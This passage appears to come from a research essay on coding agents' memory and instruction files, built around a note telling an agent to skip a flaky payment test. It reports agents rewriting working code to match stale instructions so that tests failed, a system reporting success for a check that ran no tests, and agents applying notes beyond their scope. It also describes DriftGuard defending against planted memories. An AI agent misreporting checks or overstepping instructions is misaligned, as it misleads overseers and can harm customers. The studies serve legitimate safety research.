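RepoNorm's treatment of the flaky payment test would depend on how widely the test was skipped. A single workflow doesn't establish a general obligation in RepoNorm, so one release script without the test shouldn't produce a norm. If ten services left the test out, RepoNorm might well accept the practice and label it "observed", giving an agent a verified norm that endangers customers. If the shop's AGENTS.md also required every test to pass, the conflict should send the practice to review, and the default files would omit it. RepoNorm checks whether a norm exists and where it applies, but it doesn't record who approved the norm or who would bear the consequences of a mistake.

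### When written norms go out of date

A written norm can become outdated as the project changes. *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) applied an automated checker to the instruction files of 356 repositories and found that 23.0% of them contained possible references to code that no longer exists.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small projects where the instruction file specified one convention and all the code used another. Agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those.

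Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's own instruction file. The sentence gave existing code precedence over documentation and required the agent to report every conflict. The agents now followed the code in 91.4% of their choices, and they reported conflicts in all 160 runs.

This is an impressive result for one sentence, but the instruction is sound only if the code is right. In the shop, where AGENTS.md requires every test and the release script leaves one out, it would probably lead the agent to follow the script. Xu and Wu suggest a better distinction for companies that train models, between descriptions and rules. "We use print for progress messages" describes the code, so an agent can check whether it is still true. "Run the tests before you commit" is a rule, and code that breaks it doesn't make it outdated. Their sentence doesn't include this distinction, and they tested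 only projects in which the file was wrong. The requirement to report conflicts is useful either way, because somebody at the shop would at least learn that the script conflicts with the rule.

Outdated instructions can also make a failed check look as if it passed. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, studied three real cases in 732 runs. In one, a project had moved some of its tests to a new folder, but the command in its AGENTS.md still named the old one. The command found no tests and failed. But the agents had usually passed its output through a second command that trims long text, so the system reported the second command's success instead. In 19 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs with the outdated command, its first check of the repair ran no tests.

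The agents still fixed the bug in nearly every run, so measuring task success alone would not have revealed the problem. At the shop, a payment test that reported success without running anything could be worse than a skipped test, because the release record would show a pass.

No agent corrected an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. The projects' developers had also left the outdated lines in place through 2, 13 and 4 later edits, so an edited file can still be out of date. Correcting a line worked better than deleting it. In one project, agents used the old folder in 20 of 80 runs after the researchers deleted the line naming it, apparently guessing the location from the layout of the code. They never used it when the line gave the new location.

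Similarly, an agent that loses its note about the payment test could relearn the habit from the release script. A better remedy is to replace the note with "If the payment test fails, run it twice more, and hold the release if it keeps failing" and restore the test in the script.

Software can catch some outdated notes. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a script that warns the agent at the start of a session if code has changed but the related documents haven't. The script could flag the note if somebody rewrites the payment test, but not if the bank replaces its unreliable server, because nothing in the repository would change.

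### Comparing memory with a fixed record

The Stability- and Safety-Governed Memory framework (SSGM), which Lam and colleagues proposed in March 2026, would put checks between an agent and its memory. A write check rejects any entry that logically contradicts protected core facts. A read check filters out entries that are stale, come from an untrusted source or belong to someone else. The system also keeps a permanent log of what happened and periodically uses it to correct the working memory.

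Lam and colleagues have not tested SSGM. They expect its checks to slow agents down, and warn that a strict check on what enters memory could reject legitimate updates, such as a user's new address.

If repeated summaries had dropped the word "flaky" from the note, the system could restore it from the log. But the log would also confirm that the team skipped the test and that the releases went out. The write check would stop the note only if the core facts included a rule against skipping tests. "Skip the flaky payment test" doesn't logically contradict "customers must pay only once", even though following it may lead to customers paying twice.

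SSGM's method for removing stale memories has a more serious problem. It gives each entry a freshness score

w = exp(−(t/η)^κ),

where t is the time since the entry was last used, η sets how quickly entries fade and κ sets the shape of the decline. Suppose η is 28 days, κ is 1 and the system drops entries below 0.5. A note that nobody uses disappears after about 19 days. If the shop releases every week and the agent uses the note each time, the score never falls below exp(−7/28), or about 0.78, so the note stays forever. Counting from the last use keeps a habit fresh precisely because the agent keeps repeating it.

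### Tracing a change to one memory

A developer could test how a memory affects an agent instead of examining the memory's content. *DriftGuard*, mentioned earlier as a way to find which memory changed an agent's behavior, does this in two stages.

In the first stage, before deployment, the system pauses an agent just before it acts and has a language model rewrite one retrieved memory to remove anything that looks malicious or unsafe. It continues the task twice from the same point, once with the original memory and once with the rewritten one, and compares the results. It repeats this three times and takes the majority result. Doing this for every memory during real work would be far too slow, so in the second stage a smaller model, trained on these comparisons, predicts which memories are dangerous. The system rewrites those before the agent acts.

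In one set of tests with planted memories, DriftGuard reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 46.7% to 5.3% and raised the share of tasks the agent completed from 47.7% to 77.3%. It added about 1.5 seconds per task.

Its accuracy depends on how rare bad memories are. On the hardest benchmark, about 4% of the memories caused drift. With one of the agents tested, DriftGuard could find 55% of these if it also flagged 10% of the rest. The share of flagged memories that were really harmful would then be

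0.041 × 0.55 / (0.041 × 0.55 + 0.959 × 0.10) ≈ 19%.

So about four in five rewrites would alter a memory that had done no harm. A stricter threshold would reduce these false alarms but miss more harmful memories.

All of these tests used memories planted by an attacker. The agent's note about the payment test is honest, and it would not affect most of DriftGuard's score.

| Part of the score | What counts as drift | The flaky-test note |
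|---|---|---|
| Action change | The agent acts differently with the rewritten memory | Yes, if the rewrite removes the advice to skip |
| Attack removal | An attack stops succeeding | No, because nobody is attacking |
| Violation removal | A policy violation disappears | Only if a policy forbids skipping the test |
| Task recovery | A failed task now succeeds | No, because the release already succeeded |

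Whether DriftGuard would catch the note therefore depends largely on whether the rewriting model treats the advice as unsafe, and "skip the flaky payment test" sounds like ordinary engineering. Even if the rewriting model did treat it as unsafe, the model used during deployment was trained on attacks and might miss an honest mistake. The method also changes only one memory at a time. If the agent had three notes about skipping the test, rewriting any one of them might not change the agent's behavior, so all three would look harmless.

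The comparison would still be useful for honest habits if developers changed what it counts as a violation. They could replay a release that contains a real payment fault, with and without the note, and count a double charge as a violation. Nobody seems to have trained DriftGuard this way.

### Expiry dates and named approvers

Giving each note a fixed expiry date, however often it is used, would avoid the problem with SSGM's freshness score. The note would lapse on that date unless somebody confirmed that the reason for it still held. But useful notes would lapse too, and people might renew them all without reading them. A team could limit both problems by setting early expiry dates only for notes that tell an agent to skip a check, stop asking questions or work outside one repository.

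A note could also include who approved the practice and why. Zhu and colleagues recommend keeping the reasons and priorities behind design decisions. SSGM would record where each memory came from, but a trustworthy source may still lack the authority to set a practice. For example, the agent may have accurately recorded the habit of a junior developer who has no authority over payments.

With both additions, the note might read:

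> If the payment test fails while the bank's test server is down, check one payment by hand before releasing. This rule applies only to this repository. The lead engineer approved it on 3 March, and it expires on 3 June.

An agent that read this note on the second project would have three reasons not to skip the test. It might still skip the test, since agents in the earlier experiments often applied notes more broadly than their wording allowed. None of the studies discussed here tested whether an expiry date or a named approver makes agents apply notes more carefully.

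### Reviewing notes and skills files

Human reviewers could catch what these fields miss, but they may have a lot to read. RepoNorm's default files contained 1,990 entries for 14 versions of the six projects, or about 142 per version. At a minute each, the entries for one version would take over two hours to review.

He and colleagues built a page where maintainers can accept or reject the norms that the tool set aside, but they tested it with an AI reviewer. The reviewer added many more norms to the files, which raised the share of relevant norms that were fully covered from 22% to 52%, but the share of entries that were entirely correct fell from 86% to 75%. Review can therefore add mistakes as well as remove them, at least when the reviewer is a language model.

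Two people independently checked a sample of 140 entries and agreed on 90% of them, which suggests that people can judge fairly consistently whether a norm exists. They did not judge whether the norm was good, which is harder because bad advice learned from honest work often looks sensible. The shop's developers would probably approve the note about the payment test, since it describes what they do. The reviewer should instead be someone responsible for payments, and should see the circumstances that produced the note as well as its one line of advice.

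### Testing the agent with its memory loaded

Developers usually test a model before it has any notes, but customers use it with all the notes it has stored since. Vaid argues that evaluations should let agents see other agents' graded work, since models can behave differently in a team. By the same reasoning, a company should test an agent with its stored memory before moving it to a new project.

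Testing the flaky-test agent this way would take two tasks. In the first, the bank's server is down and the lead engineer has approved the exception, so the agent should check a payment by hand and release. In the second, the test is reliable and has just caught a fault that charges customers twice, so the agent should hold the release. The tester would run both tasks with the agent's notes, no notes, and irrelevant notes of the same length. An agent that always runs the test and holds the release whenever it fails would pass the second task but fail the first, just as a model that never uses input from others has perfect resistance but no receptivity.

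This test is expensive when failures are rare. If the notes cause the agent to release the faulty version 5% of the time, the tester needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once (1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95). The result also applies only to the notes the agent had that day. A company could save money by testing only when notes move to another project or when a new note removes a safeguard.

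Some of the tasks should also test for transfer by involving checks that none of the notes mention, such as making a backup.
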